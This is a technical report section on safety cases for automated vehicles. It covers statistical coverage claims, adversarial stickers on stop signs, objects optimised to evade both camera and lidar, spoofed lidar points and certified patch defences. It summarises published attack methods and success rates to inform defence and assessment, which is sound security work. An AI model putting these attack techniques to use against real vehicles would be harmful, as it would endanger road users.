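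*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of this argument for road approval in Singapore. Analysts record real driving, break it into elementary events and estimate a probability distribution for each parameter, such as the speed of a car that cuts in. They draw test scenarios from these distributions, favouring the dangerous extremes, and run them in simulation. They then repeat some of these scenarios on a test track and on the road.

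Testing known scenarios is not enough, so the statistical half of the argument has to cover what those tests miss. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report that nobody can fully specify a perception system except by defining its training data, so tests of it are generally incomplete.

### What three million clean approaches support

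The calculation that turned a record without attacks into an upper limit on their rate also works for missed signs. If the car misses each stop sign with probability r, independently of the others, the limit after n clean approaches follows from

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. About 3 million approaches without a miss therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below one per million. The invented fleet, with its 10 million approaches a year, would need just under four months to collect them. If it missed one sign, it would need about 4.7 million approaches to support the same claim.

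The approaches also have to be independent. If 2,000 cars pass the same 2,000 junctions every day, a hedge that hides one sign will hide it every time. In the extreme case, where the car either always or never sees a given sign, the fleet has tested only 2,000 junctions. The rule then shows only that the car misses the sign at fewer than 0.15% of such junctions. Natural conditions fall between this extreme and full independence, because light and weather change from day to day.

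The rule also assumes that the test approaches come from the same distribution as those in service. A developer can reasonably argue this for mud and low sun, but an attacker changes the distribution.

### The ratio between two distributions

Let x stand for everything about one approach that affects the outcome, including the look of the sign, the light and the traffic. Let p(x) be the probability of x in natural conditions and q(x) its probability when an attacker is at work. The loss ℓ(x) is 1 if the car misses the sign and 0 if it does not. The two expected losses are

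natural loss = Σ p(x) ℓ(x)

loss under attack = Σ q(x) ℓ(x)

If some number Λ satisfies q(x) ≤ Λ p(x) for every x, then

loss under attack ≤ Λ × natural loss

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses the same condition to limit how often a classifier declines to answer, and the step also works for missed signs.

In the invented fleet, one approach in 10,000 involves a hard-to-read sign, and the cars miss one in 100 of those, so the overall miss rate is 0.000001. Suppose somebody smears ordinary mud on every sign, making them all hard to read in the usual ways. Each kind of hard-to-read sign becomes 10,000 times as common, so Λ is 10,000. The bound is 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%, which matches the actual miss rate with the mud.

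Now suppose the person copies one splash pattern that accounts for one in a million dirty signs and always hides the sign from the network. Λ rises to 10 billion, and the bound becomes 10,000 misses per approach. The bound still holds but is useless, because the car can miss at most one sign per approach. With a natural miss rate of one per million, the bound becomes uninformative once Λ reaches a million. For a printed pattern that never occurs naturally, p(x) is zero and no finite Λ exists. The natural loss could then be zero even if the car misses the altered sign every time.

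The ratio is manageable for some conditions. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) cut a simulated vehicle's sensor range in steps from 80 metres to 15. They weighted each result by an assumed probability that natural visibility is at least that bad. At 15 metres the vehicle always crashed, but the weight was 0.00674, which gave a risk score of about 0.00026. If somebody produced that visibility deliberately on every drive, the weight would be 1 and the score about 0.038, or 148 times as high. An analyst can make this correction because poor visibility also occurs naturally, in fog.

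Ploeg and colleagues propose tests that give extra weight to dangerous extremes, and these tests depend on the same ratio. A tester can make heavy braking a hundred times as common as it is on the road, then divide its contribution by a hundred to recover the natural risk. This makes testing much faster, but a scenario with zero probability under the estimated distribution will never come up, however strongly the tester favours the extremes.

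Goldwasser and colleagues also give a bound that needs no ratio. For misses, the loss under attack is at most the natural loss plus the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If 200 of the fleet's 10 million approaches are to an altered sign, this distance is at most 0.00002, and the fleet will miss at most about 210 signs a year on average. The bound is sound, but to calculate it the analyst must assume how many approaches will involve an altered sign, which nobody knows.

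More test driving helps very little, because an attacker needs to find only one error and can then repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier on handwritten letters, finding some that it misread and putting many copies of those into the test set. An attacker can likewise copy a sticker that works at one junction.

### Adding known attacks to the scenario catalogue

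The most obvious repair is to test published attacks alongside snow and glare. A developer should do this because a failure that researchers had already described would be hard to excuse. But each added test covers only an attack that somebody has already thought of.

Some protection carries over to new attacks. *IPG* (2025) trained an object detector on a wide range of generated patches, and the success rate of patches not seen in training fell by about 35%. This is a useful gain, but it does not justify treating unseen patches as covered.

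A catalogue can also miss combinations of its own entries. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches were more effective on pictures with added sensor-like noise. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, fell to between 1.6% and 3.4%, depending on the type of noise. A car could therefore pass a test with a sticker on a sign in good light and another with a clean sign in poor light, yet fail when the sign has a sticker and the light is poor. Fifty induced conditions and fifty natural ones make 2,500 pairs, which are feasible to test in simulation but not on a test track.

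A developer can get some idea of how far the catalogue generalises by keeping one family of attacks, such as shadows, out of development and testing the finished car on it. A bad result would show that the car handles only the attacks its engineers prepared for, while a good result is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks, since the next attacker may use one from outside the catalogue.

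### Excluding attacks from the operational design domain

A developer could instead declare that the car is not designed for altered signs. Excluding snow is legitimate because the car can measure the temperature, receive a forecast and stop operating when snow begins to fall. Ploeg and colleagues include this ability in their definition of SOTIF, which requires the system to stay within its design boundaries or take countermeasures when it leaves them.

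If a sticker prevents a car from detecting a sign, the car has no indication that it has left its operational design domain, so it drives on. Excluding stickered signs from that domain therefore simplifies the safety case but doesn't protect anyone at the junction.

To enforce the exclusion, the car needs a detector for altered signs, which may be nearly as hard to build as a network that reads them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a version of this. Suppose a detector labels clean pictures correctly. For any picture within distance ε of a clean one, it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Anyone who has this detector can, in principle, correctly classify every picture altered by up to ε/2:

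1. Run the detector on the altered picture, and accept its label if it raises no alarm.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture that raises none. The search must succeed, because the clean original is among them.
3. Use the label of the picture found. That picture is within ε of the original, so its label must be right.

The search would take far too long to run in practice, but researchers know of no way to build a robust classifier even with unlimited computing time. A claim to have built such a detector therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built the classifier. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Earlier re-evaluations, including one Tramèr co-wrote, had broken many of these detectors completely.

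The proof measures alterations by distance, whereas a sticker is confined to one area, which may make it easier to detect. The result is therefore a reason to distrust strong claims about sticker detectors, but it does not prove that the detectors must fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a guarantee against arbitrary inputs, for a classifier that may abstain. Their method compares the trained classifier with alternatives that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs, and abstains where they disagree. It needs the whole batch, but a car has only one sign and about three seconds. For some kinds of model, keeping errors and needless abstentions below ε also takes at least on the order of d/ε² examples, where d measures how flexible the model is. If ε is one in a million, that is a trillion examples even if d is 1, or 100,000 years of approaches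 by the invented fleet. The method is more promising as an overnight check on images from many cars, where copies of one strange sign would stand out.

False alarms limit this repair too. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), which develops the same approach, points out that the guarantee is worthless if the model abstains often on familiar data. A detector that rejected one clean sign in 1,000 would interrupt the fleet's journeys 10,000 times a year. People could also strand a car by deliberately setting off the detector.

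### Searching for failures

A developer can also search for patterns as an attacker would, using full access to the network. Finding a sticker that makes the network miss the sign proves that the failure exists, but failing to find one shows only that this search did not work.

Researchers have often wrongly concluded that a network is robust because a search for errors failed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, revisited several published defences, including image compression and random resizing. These defences had made the gradient that standard attacks follow vanish, so the attacks stalled although the errors remained. Ford and colleagues also noted that, of the hundreds of defence papers published since 2014, they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

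When a search finds nothing, the rule of three bounds only the success rate of the developer's own search program. If 3,000 runs from random starting points all fail, then fewer than 0.1% of such runs would succeed, at 95% confidence. An attacker with a better program draws patterns from a different distribution, and the ratio between the two distributions is again unknown.

The team can at least check that its search works. It can train a copy of the network to miss a particular pattern and see whether the search finds that pattern. It can also test the network on inputs with random noise, since none of the failed defences that Ford and colleagues examined had improved performance on such inputs. Both checks would reveal a search that was unable to find failures, but neither would prove that there are no failures when the search finds none.

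### Claiming the worst case over a bounded set

The remaining repair avoids the ratio altogether. Let D be a set of alterations, such as every pattern that covers up to a fifth of the sign face. If the expected loss is at most b for every alteration in D, then

loss under attack ≤ b

for any attacker who stays within D, whatever that attacker prefers or knows. The developer no longer has to predict which pattern somebody will choose. An attacker who steps outside D escapes the claim entirely.

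The choice of D matters a great deal. Some methods can prove that a network's answer will not change within a certain distance of a given picture. One of them, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Yan and Yin give the formula for the guaranteed distance and a second theorem, which shows that a network could produce the same votes and still fail beyond that distance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the network recognises the stop sign in 99% of the copies. The guaranteed distance is then about 0.58. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves a colour picture by about 1.7, so the guarantee, though sound, does not cover a sticker one pixel in size.

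For a junction, D should therefore limit the area of the alteration and allow any colours within it. Exact verification over such a set is difficult. Yan and Yin report that formal verification methods give relatively exact bounds but take too much computing time for large models.

Even a complete proof would be about pixels, so someone still has to show that D contains the images a real sticker produces. A retroreflective patch that covers a fifth of the sign by day might reflect so much light from the headlights at night that glare spreads over the rest of the sign in the camera image. That image would then fall outside D, even though the patch is no larger. The team can reduce the gap between D and real images by photographing real materials through the car's own camera and checking how far their effects spread.

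### Whether fixing natural failures also stops attacks

Ford and colleagues argue that natural and induced failures, which this report has so far treated as separate problems, are closely connected. If they are right, a developer that makes its network more robust to ordinary noise will also make it harder to attack.

Their argument starts with a simple classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Somebody adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

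d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small picture, 32 pixels square, is about 5.5 away, because the noise adds up over 3,072 colour values. An error rate of 1% in conspicuous noise thus implies an error more than 20 times closer, where an attacker can find it.

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on two standard image collections. Most of the nearest errors they found were at roughly the predicted distance. Training on noisy pictures and training on adversarial examples each improved both kinds of robustness. Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem, which holds for any model, that a given error rate in noise limits how far a typical noisy picture can be from an error. Gilmer, Metz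 and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier explored a similar geometric explanation on a simple artificial dataset.

This is good evidence that vulnerability to small adversarial changes is not a separate, mysterious defect. But the formula also shows that the distance d to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate in noise falls. Doubling d from 0.23 to 0.46 requires reducing that rate from 1% to less than two in a million. If the network made no errors in 3 million noisy pictures, the formula would support a distance of about 0.48, much less than the distance produced by turning a single pixel from black to white.

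Noise is also a poor substitute for weather. Both kinds of training made the networks less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. The way test pictures were stored could matter even more. One network correctly classified 57% of very noisy pictures but only 10% of the compressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. A team that tests on compressed recordings may therefore be measuring the effects of compression as well as the car's performance. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* reports more encouraging results.

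This 2023 paper describes a training method that improved robustness to both attacks and several kinds of image corruption, but it also reports that robustness to one type of random noise does not usually carry over to another.

For patches, the link can even reverse. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared two classifiers of similar size that they had trained in the same way. ResNet50 is a conventional image network, while DeiT-small is a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into squares and learns how much weight to give each. They took pictures that both networks had classified correctly, altered some of the 196 squares in each picture, and counted each network's errors.

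| Alteration | ResNet50 errors | DeiT-small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 32 squares | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Natural corruption of 96 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption of the whole picture | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial pattern in one square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial pattern in two squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial pattern in four squares | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer did better under every natural corruption and worse under every attack. Gu and colleagues found that it pays little attention to naturally corrupted squares, but that an adversarial pattern can draw its attention. A developer who chose the transformer because it did better in rain and dirt could therefore make the car easier to attack.

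These were digital attacks with full access to the networks, and the patches had to line up exactly with the transformer's squares. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that a one-pixel shift could sharply reduce their success. Nobody can align a sticker that precisely with a moving car's camera image. However, the paper set out to create patches that work without such alignment, so a developer should not rely on this limitation.

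Other results suggest the opposite. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, transformers withstood patches, with and without noise, much better than conventional networks. The results may differ because these patches came from an existing collection, whereas Gu and colleagues optimised theirs against each network. *IPG* reports that training a detector on patches improved its handling of ordinary obstructions, and suggests that training a detector to cope with ordinary obstructions may also make it harder to fool with a patch.

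Reducing natural failures is thus worthwhile in itself and may also remove some attacks. The developer has to measure how many by attacking the actual network, because performance in natural conditions doesn't reliably predict even which of two networks will better resist an adversarial patch.

### Two claims for the stop sign

The original coverage claim for the junction was that the car misses fewer than one stop sign per million approaches. The developer should replace it with two claims that rest on different evidence.

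| | Natural conditions | Induced conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operational design domain, the car misses fewer than one stop sign per million approaches, at 95% confidence | The car stops at the line for any pattern covering up to a fifth of the sign face, by day or in headlights, if its map marks the junction and its position is correct |
| Evidence | About 3 million representative approaches without a miss | A worst-case argument that covers every pattern in the set |
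| Main assumption | Future approaches resemble those in the test | The attacker stays within the set |
| Outside the claim | Anything somebody does in order to affect the car | Larger patches, lasers, false positions and unmapped junctions |
| Reasons to reopen | New software, new roads or a change in traffic | New software, a new material or an attack that crosses the stated limits |

The induced claim has to be no stronger than its evidence. A claim about "any pattern" requires an argument that covers every pattern. If the team has only searched, it should make a weaker claim, for example that it found no pattern that made the car cross the line in 500 hours of searching with full access. An assessor may accept that as useful evidence, but shouldn't enter it in the safety case as a guarantee.

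The developer may not need to prove anything about the network. If the planning software stops the car at every junction marked on the map, whatever the camera reports, engineers can inspect and test that rule directly. The claim then holds for any pattern on the sign, even one that covers its whole face. It still depends on a correct map and a correct estimate of the car's position, which is why the claim includes both as conditions.

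If the team can show only that the car rarely fails within the set, the break-even calculation uses the worst failure rate in the set as the miss rate for an altered sign. It takes the natural miss rate from the natural claim. An analyst should not average the two rates, because that would again require knowing how often people alter signs.

The team also has to decide in advance how to count a miss caused by a sticker of unknown origin, because after months without a miss, engineers will be tempted to call it an attack and keep the count of natural misses at zero. The safer rule is to count every such miss against the natural claim unless independent evidence, such as footage of somebody targeting the cars, shows that it was caused deliberately. One counted miss raises the required number of approaches from 3 million to about 4.7 million, which adds roughly two months of driving for the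 hypothetical fleet.

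## Choosing measures that hold when the attacker adapts

The developer of the stop-sign car can support the claim about altered signs without improving the network, because the car stops wherever its map marks a junction. Engineers usually do well to start with changes like this, which make the car depend less on the cue an attacker can alter. They can then add a different type of sensor and check whether the sensor data are plausible. Hardening the network comes later because it is expensive and its benefit is hard to verify. If too much risk remains, the developer can restrict the car's operation or make it stop when its perception is uncertain.

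| Measure | Induced conditions it addresses | Cost in ordinary driving | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and sign memory | Anything that hides or alters a known sign | Needless stops where the map is out of date | Falsify the car's position, or choose an unmapped junction |
| Different sensor | Conditions that affect one kind of sensor, such as a lamp or a sticker | More false alarms, if either sensor can make the car brake | Build something that defeats both |
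| Checks over time and against physics | Brief or physically impossible signals | Later reactions to real objects | Send a longer or more consistent signal |
| Hardened camera and network | Glare, and patterns within an agreed set | Lower accuracy on clean signs, more computing | Step outside the set |
| Restricted speed or area | Most conditions, by allowing more time or avoiding the place | Slower or cancelled trips | Trigger the restriction where it hurts |
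| Stopping when in doubt | Anything the car can notice | Needless stops | Create doubt |

### Making the sign matter less

A map protects the junction only if the camera cannot override it. If the software uses whichever source has higher confidence, a sticker that produces a confident "speed limit" reading could cancel the stop. The camera should be able to add a stop that the map lacks, but never remove one that the map contains. Mud, shadows, reflective film and a lamp shining into the lens then cannot cancel the stop at a mapped junction.

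A car that stops at every mapped stop sign will stop needlessly wherever the road authority has removed a sign that is still on the map, and a driver following it may not expect the stop. The car still needs its camera to detect new signs that are not yet mapped and signs held up by road workers. Stopping at mapped signs also does nothing against a false stop sign. Ignoring every unmapped sign would protect against false ones, but the car would then drive past a road worker holding a real one.

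Sign memory works in a similar way. If a car stores a sign after one good reading, an attacker has to hide the sign for the whole approach. A fleet can share that memory and keep it for days. If forty cars read a stop sign yesterday and a car misses it today, that car should still stop and report the location. But a false sign that fooled the first few cars could also enter the shared memory, so a person should confirm new signs before the fleet relies on them.

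Both measures depend on an accurate estimate of the car's position. The engineer should therefore have the car check its satellite position against the distance measured by its wheel sensors and against landmarks identified by lidar. Roadside transmitters could also signal the stop sign's presence by radio, but attackers could try to imitate the message. Kühr and colleagues consider the security benefit of such digital signalling underexplored.

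### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose the car gets a second sensor that can also recognise the sign, perhaps a lidar that picks out the octagonal plate. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(second sensor misses | camera misses)

If two sensors each miss one sign in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same sign one time in a million, so the second sensor reduces misses by a factor of 1,000. Natural misses are seldom fully independent, since fog affects both cameras and lidars, but the improvement can still be large.

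Now suppose an attack defeats the camera in 50% of trials and both sensors in 30%. The last factor in the formula is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.001, so the second sensor reduces misses by a factor of only 1.7. For the invented fleet, with 50 approaches a day for four days, an altered sign causes 12 conflicts instead of 20. The break-even rate improves from one altered sign in 67 years to one in 40 years.

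A test would miss this if the team reused the sticker that it optimised against the camera alone. The second sensor would probably still miss one sign in 1,000, and both sensors would fail in only 0.0005 of trials, which would suggest a break-even rate of 15 altered signs a year. But the attacker has no reason to keep using the old sticker once the car has a new sensor.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that a single object can go undetected by both sensors. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser returns, whereas a sticker changes its colours but barely affects a lidar. The team used a computer to adjust the surfaces of digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car until neither the camera network nor the lidar network detected them. The networks came from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source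 driving systems.

The team inserted each object into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car. It counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, because no rule for combining their outputs could then recover it. The attacks succeeded in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the pair of networks. Random dents of about the same size worked on the cone in only 8% of scenes, so nearly all of the effect came from the optimisation.

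Evidence from physical objects is more limited. The team printed the altered cone at 1:6.67 scale and scanned it with a real camera and lidar on a miniature road. The system missed it at 18 of 20 positions (90%, with a 95% interval of 68 to 99%) and detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

Cao and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the networks, and they tested only systems that combine finished detections by fixed rules. Objects built for one pair of networks still worked against the other pairs about 75% of the time. The team did not drive a real car at a full-size cone with both sensors running, so the results give no success rate on a vehicle. They do show that an engineer can't assume a camera and a lidar will fail independently.

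An attacker may not need to affect both sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five algorithms that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They disturbed one sensor at a time. Even moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image severely degraded both tasks, while disturbing the radar generally had smaller effects. They attribute the difference to the algorithms' heavy reliance on detailed camera features. They did not optimise the disturbances against the algorithms, so a more capable attacker might do better.

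In those systems, the radar kept working but could not compensate for the camera. An engineer should therefore check how much the combined output depends on each sensor, as well as how often each one fails. Feeding false data to one sensor at a time in simulation is an easy way to measure that dependence.

An attacker can sometimes get around a requirement that the sensors agree. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, which adds false lidar points that are consistent with the camera image. The attack affected systems that combined the two sensors at several stages. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also lists an attack on timing that makes a system combine data from different moments.

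A second sensor is still worth having because it handles many natural failures and may force an attacker to use a printed object or a laser instead of a sticker. That lowers the attack feasibility rating, which the factor of 1.7 does not reflect. For the stop-sign car, the lidar is probably most useful for detecting the crossing vehicle. If the engineer lets it trigger emergency braking directly, a misled camera cannot suppress the detection, but the car will also brake for more false echoes.

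### Checks over time and against physics

Real vehicles don't appear for a tenth of a second and vanish, so a car could brake only after its lidar has reported an obstacle in ten successive scans. At ten scans a second this takes one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. The check would filter out brief false echoes, but it would also delay braking for a child who runs into the road.

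Attackers can often sustain a signal long enough to pass such a check. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks lasting 32 lidar scans, or 3.2 seconds, because existing equipment can sustain an attack for several seconds and current detectors store at most about 32 scans. A car at 50 km/h that waited for the false signal to end would travel 44 metres, more than its stopping distance of about 40 metres.

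Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors on false vehicles and on real ones whose laser returns they had removed. Detectors with better scores on ordinary benchmarks tended to miss fewer real vehicles but accept more false ones. The team attributes the increase in false detections to the common practice of pasting recorded objects into other scenes during training. Choosing the detector with the best ordinary score may therefore make it easier for an attacker to force the car to brake. The tests were simulations based on published measurements of laser equipment, so a particular car could behave differently.

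Physical checks detect signals that no real object could produce. A solid vehicle should block the laser returns from whatever is behind it, and a car's position shouldn't jump 30 metres while its wheels turn once. But in *ATLAS*, the false vehicles did hide objects behind them, and some stayed at a fixed point on the road as the car approached. A simple check for either property would have accepted them. Such checks work best when passing them requires equipment or timing that the attacker is unlikely to have. They can also reject real objects whose returns look odd because of glass, spray or wet roads.

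### Hardening the camera and the network

The camera is a better place to start than the network when defending against glare. Kühr and colleagues showed on a hardware testbed that high-dynamic-range imaging can reduce the effect of a blinding light. A high-dynamic-range camera combines measurements made with different sensitivities, so a light that saturates one may leave another usable. The technique also helps with low sun, although combining pictures taken at slightly different moments can smear moving objects.

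For stickers, the standard way to harden a network is adversarial training. It solves two opposing problems at once:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in D(x) of L( f_θ(x′), y ) ]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *D(x)* is the set of permitted alterations of picture *x*, and *L* is the loss for the correct label *y*. The inner maximum is the attacker's best alteration, and the outer minimum is the developer's best response to it. In practice, training repeats these steps:

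1. Take some training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Search for the alteration of each picture that most increases the loss of the current network. *Projected gradient descent*, the usual method according to Yan and Yin, takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly.
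4. Search again, because the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

A ten-step search requires ten gradient calculations before each adjustment and one for the adjustment itself, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. Shorter searches save time but can miss the alterations that matter. When Cao and colleagues trained a camera network with two steps, their attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Adding adversarial objects to the training data instead reduced the success rate to 69%.

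If *D* contains only faint changes to every pixel, the network may learn little about stickers. The developer should use the set from the hazard record as *D*. The developer should then retest the network in fog and at low contrast, because Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy in those conditions.

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no patch of a given size can change the answer for certain pictures. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, works with any image classifier and hides parts of the picture in turn:

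1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a square mask over a different part. The masks overlap, so any patch of the assumed size fits completely under at least one of them.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. If they don't, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
4. If no such label passes this test, return the majority label.

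The proof requires the network to label the clean picture correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask covers it completely. The masked picture is then the same as it was without the patch, so the network gives the correct label, whatever second mask is added. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but that label cannot pass step 3, because adding the covering mask restores the correct one. The procedure therefore returns the correct label whether it starts in the majority or the minority.

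*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 2,000 pictures of German road signs. At first the method certified almost nothing, because a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the number. The team then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra training on signs whose centres were hidden. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

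| Training and defence | Correct on clean signs | Correct on signs with the test patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | None |
| Ordinary training, double masking | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training with masks, double masking | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The certificate covers one square patch of 2.4% of the picture, a typical size given that *CertMask* (2025) evaluates patches of 1 to 3% on large photographs. If a stop sign just fills the picture, that patch covers about 3% of its face, while the hazard record allows a fifth. A square patch covering a fifth of the face would need masks more than half as wide as the picture, and two of those could hide most of the sign. Certified accuracy generally falls as patches grow, and it fell almost linearly for one method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*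 (2025). The certificate also does not cover two small stickers placed far apart.

The loss of accuracy on clean signs may matter more. The full defence misclassifies 6.3% of them, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary network. On signs with the test patch, its accuracy is 9.1 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Given the 5.5-point loss on clean signs, the defence would reduce the total number of errors only if more than 38% of all signs carried a patch. This comparison treats all errors alike and ignores the attacker's choice of dangerous junctions, but even a large correction for these factors would leave the defence a poor replacement for the ordinary network.

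The developer could run it alongside the ordinary network and have the car stop if either detects a stop sign. The car would then miss no more clean stop signs than before, though it would make more needless stops. Double masking also needs between 36 and 666 classifications per picture, or up to 6,660 a second for a camera taking ten pictures a second.

The developer obtains certificates from clean test pictures with known labels, but a car on the road receives pictures that may already contain a patch, so a certified accuracy of 60% does not mean that the car can tell which signs are safe. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify patched pictures after deployment. The 60% is also an average, and the rate may vary widely between signs. A stop sign's rate could be well above 60% because its distinctive outline stays partly visible when a mask covers the lettering, so the developer should measure it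 separately.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

An *adaptive attack* takes the defence into account. If the car compresses each picture to remove a sticker's fine detail, the attacker includes compression in the search for a pattern that survives it. If the car uses a second network to detect stickers, the attacker looks for a pattern that fools both networks. A defence that makes random changes to the picture is vulnerable to a pattern that works on average over those changes.

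Many defences failed under such attacks because their developers had tested them only with attacks designed for the undefended network, as had the developers of defences that made the gradient vanish. Cao and colleagues tried four ways of cleaning up sensor data before detection. The best, which smooths out isolated values, reduced the success rate of their object to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. They did not redesign the object to survive smoothing, and they note that adaptive attacks are known to bypass all four methods. The 66% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing or doesn't adapt to it.

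The test patches in the road-sign experiment were not adaptive either, because Saxena and colleagues optimised them against the network without masking and placed them at random. The 85.7% in the table is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible patch of that size, and the certificate gives a lower limit of 60.0%. An assessor can use the lower figure without knowing the attacker's skill, provided the patch is no larger than that size and the real pictures resemble the test set.

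For a defence without a certificate, the assessor should require evidence on these points:

- The testers knew how the defence works and had its code and parameters.
- They optimised new patterns against the complete defended system, including any tracker, sticker detector or map check that the safety argument relies on.
- They used at least one search that needs no gradient, in case the defence makes the gradient useless.
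- The success rate rose when they allowed larger patches, and approached 100% when the pattern could cover the whole sign. If it did not, the search was probably broken.
- They measured performance on clean signs and the rate of false alarms with the same settings as in the attack tests.
- They repeated the most successful patterns on the vehicle, with real materials.

The fourth point applies to the network's reading of the sign. If the car also uses its map to decide when to stop, covering the whole sign should not change how it behaves, and testers should look for attacks that combine tampering with the sign and a false position.

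These tests take much longer than rerunning a published attack, and they can still miss a better attack. Shen and colleagues counted 48 papers with new attacks on driving systems but only eight with effective new defences, so a developer should expect new attacks to outnumber effective defences. If the budget allows only one thorough adaptive test, the team should test the measure that supports most of the safety argument.

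### Slowing down and staying away

Driving more slowly towards junctions helps against most ways of hiding a sign. With the braking formula and values used for the test robot, a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 20 metres from 30 km/h. An attacker who could let the sign become readable at 35 metres when the car was travelling at 50 km/h has to keep it hidden for another 15 metres at 30 km/h. The slower car also takes more pictures of the sign at close range. Covering the last 40 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds about two seconds to each approach, which most passengers would accept.

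The developer can also keep the fleet away from unmapped junctions, and from signs that several cars have read differently, until someone has inspected them. Prompt inspection also shortens the time a sticker stays up. Security research has largely overlooked such remedies. Kühr and colleagues reviewed research on camera security and found no paper focused exclusively on countermeasures in the physical surroundings.

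An attacker can also exploit such restrictions. If two conflicting readings close a junction to the whole fleet, someone with a few dozen stickers could close a district. The operator can limit the disruption by rerouting cars and requiring a quick inspection, but it should decide in advance how many closures it can handle at once.

### Stopping the car deliberately

If a car stops whenever its perception is uncertain, an attacker can stop it by creating uncertainty. People have already stalled driverless taxis with traffic cones, and attacks on perception can have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that make a car detect an obstacle in its path or a traffic light that stays red. Sato and colleagues, whose work is cited in *ATLAS*, found that 1,000 false lidar points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking.

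A car can also stop needlessly when its perception is correct. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. They defined situations in which a planner has no good reason to change its decision, for example when the only added objects are beside the road. Their tool, PlanFuzz, moved such objects and measured how close each arrangement came to changing the decision. It found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

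One flaw appeared at a four-way stop, where Apollo gives way to vehicles and bicycles that arrived first. Its planner treated any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane's centre as waiting in traffic, although even motorway lanes are only about 3.6 metres wide. In a simulation, two bicycles parked beside the road kept the car at the stop line indefinitely, though the junction was otherwise empty.

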